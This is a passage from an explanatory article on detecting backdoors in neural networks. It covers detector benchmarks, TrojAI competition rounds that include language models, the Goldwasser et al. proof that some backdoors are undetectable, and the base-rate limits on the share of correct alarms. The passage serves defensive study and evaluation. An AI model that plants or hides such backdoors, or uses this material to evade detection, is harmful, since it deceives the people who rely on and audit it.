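No detector did best on every collection. The class-pair detector flagged more than half of the clean traffic-sign networks, possibly because some signs differ only by a digit, but it flagged none of the clean TinyImageNet networks. Neural Cleanse detected every patch backdoor on TinyImageNet but also flagged 90% of the clean networks, so its alarms there mean little. The penalty usually helped, and it lowered only one result in this table, by two points. MM-BD with the penalty still missed about half the chessboard backdoors on both collections and falsely flagged 14% and 12% of the clean networks. Each figure comes from only ten networks, so small differences may be due to chance.

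Detection also depends on the network's architecture. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four large architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The trigger was a small white shape that worked on every class, the kind the method assumes. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset. It flagged both networks in two combinations and neither in the other five. Yang and colleagues also found MM-BD weaker on a vision transformer, where the penalty raised detection of one-source patches from 42% to 78%.

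Published success rates may therefore not hold for a new model. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Attackers who know how a defence works can lower its success rate further.

### Where trigger inversion worked in TrojAI

TrojAI's tests were more independent because the teams submitted their detectors to an outside evaluator and never saw the test models. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table gives the AUC for some rounds, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

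| Round | Teams listed | Best AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, December 2020 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 1 | 0.96 | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 1 | 0.86 | |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 1 | 0.71 | |
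| Language models, April 2024 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best teams did well on both images and text, but the gap between teams in the same round shows how much detection depends on the particular search. Some entries were also searches only in a loose sense. In the language-model round, for example, one of the perfect scores came from a method that reconstructs a backdoor's output text instead of its trigger.

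A detector with a good AUC can still give an untrustworthy verdict on a single model. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower is better, and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. In August 2020, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, so it ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had answered "50%" every time.

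Reese and colleagues say the approach struggles when the trigger varies or is large in the network's features, when several triggers share a target, and when the trigger resembles ordinary data. The search can also be prohibitively slow. In one object-detection round, teams had 10 minutes per model, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. A search designed for that task finished in a few hundred seconds.

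The teams also tuned their detectors on example models from each round, and the detectors easily overfitted to those examples. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until their inventors substantially reworked them.

The evaluators separately tested detectors on unreliable backdoors. In a question-answering round, most detectors did nearly as well on models whose triggers usually failed, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. But for large language models, four detectors with perfect scores on the original test set gave widely varying results on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

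### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their proofs, the attacker controls the training and holds a secret key that lets them change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

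Their stronger theorem concerns a defender who can see everything. Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker. For every test $A$ that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(h)=\text{alarm}]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{alarm}]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the size of the underlying cryptographic problem grows. This holds even if the test can read all the weights and the training data. A detector that falsely flags 5% of honest models will therefore catch only about 5% of these backdoored ones.

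The theorem covers particular training methods, in which a simple classifier learns from a layer of randomly drawn features. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove it for the deep convolutional networks in the tests above. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add doctored images. In the proof, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so searching the training data for poisoned images would find nothing.

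A second theorem applies to any classifier but assumes a weaker defender, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even if this defender can query both the original model and the backdoored one, they can't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The theorem rules out detection through accuracy tests, but not through the class-pair search, which needs the network's gradients.

### What CBD can guarantee

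CBD, the detector of Xiang and colleagues that compares a network with others trained on the clean set, comes with a guarantee in the other direction. It must detect any backdoor that satisfies

$$d_{\max}<\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(R)-\Phi^{-1}(a)\Big)$$

Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest L2 norm of the change the trigger makes to the images used in the test, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the random noise that CBD adds. $R$ measures how well the trigger withstands that noise. For each triggered image, some share of the noisy copies is still classified as the target class, and $R$ is the lowest of these shares. The alarm level $a$ comes from the comparison networks, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse normal distribution function.

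CBD's guarantee covers small triggers that are robust to noise. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and $a=0.3$. If at least 90% of the noisy copies are still classified as the target class, CBD is certain to detect any trigger smaller than about 1.81. If only 60% are, the limit drops to about 0.78.

For random additive patterns with a norm of at most 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, but only 40% on TinyImageNet. It covered far fewer patch attacks, which change the pixels more. In the most sensitive setting, CBD detected 75% of patch attacks on CIFAR-10 and 90% on traffic signs, but the guarantee covered only 25% and 15%. The guarantee does not cover triggers that warp the image.

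CBD also has a loose mathematical limit on false alarms. If it discards a share $\beta$ of the highest comparison scores and uses a significance level $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate should stay below about $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta$, given enough comparison networks. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the limit is about 24%. At this setting, CBD falsely flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks in one experiment and none of the clean traffic-sign networks.

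The guarantee is compatible with the undetectability theorem. CBD is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor must violate the guarantee's condition, for example by failing when someone adds noise to the input. A buyer can't check the condition for a given model, because $R$ and $d_{\max}$ depend on a trigger the buyer has never seen. If CBD doesn't flag the model, the buyer can rule out only triggers that are small and robust enough to meet the condition.

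### What an alarm is worth when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if few models have a backdoor. For example, if 1% of 10,000 models are poisoned, a detector that catches 92% of backdoors and falsely flags 5% of clean models will flag 92 poisoned models and 495 clean ones. The 92% and 5% rates are close to those of MM-BD with the penalty on CIFAR-10 patches.

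| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 587 | 9,413 | 10,000 |

Only 92 of the 587 alarms, about 16%, are correct. A model that passes has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being poisoned, down from 1 in 100 before the test.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common backdoors are, and nobody has a good estimate of that. If 10% of the models were poisoned, 67% of alarms would be right, but if only 0.1% were poisoned, fewer than 2% would be. The share depends just as much on the false-alarm rate. In the 2025 tests, the class-pair detector flagged 38% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. At that rate, if 1% of models were poisoned, only about 3% of its alarms would be right, even if it caught every backdoor.

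If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, a model flagged by both would have a backdoor 77% of the time. But the clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams wrongly flagged suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower.
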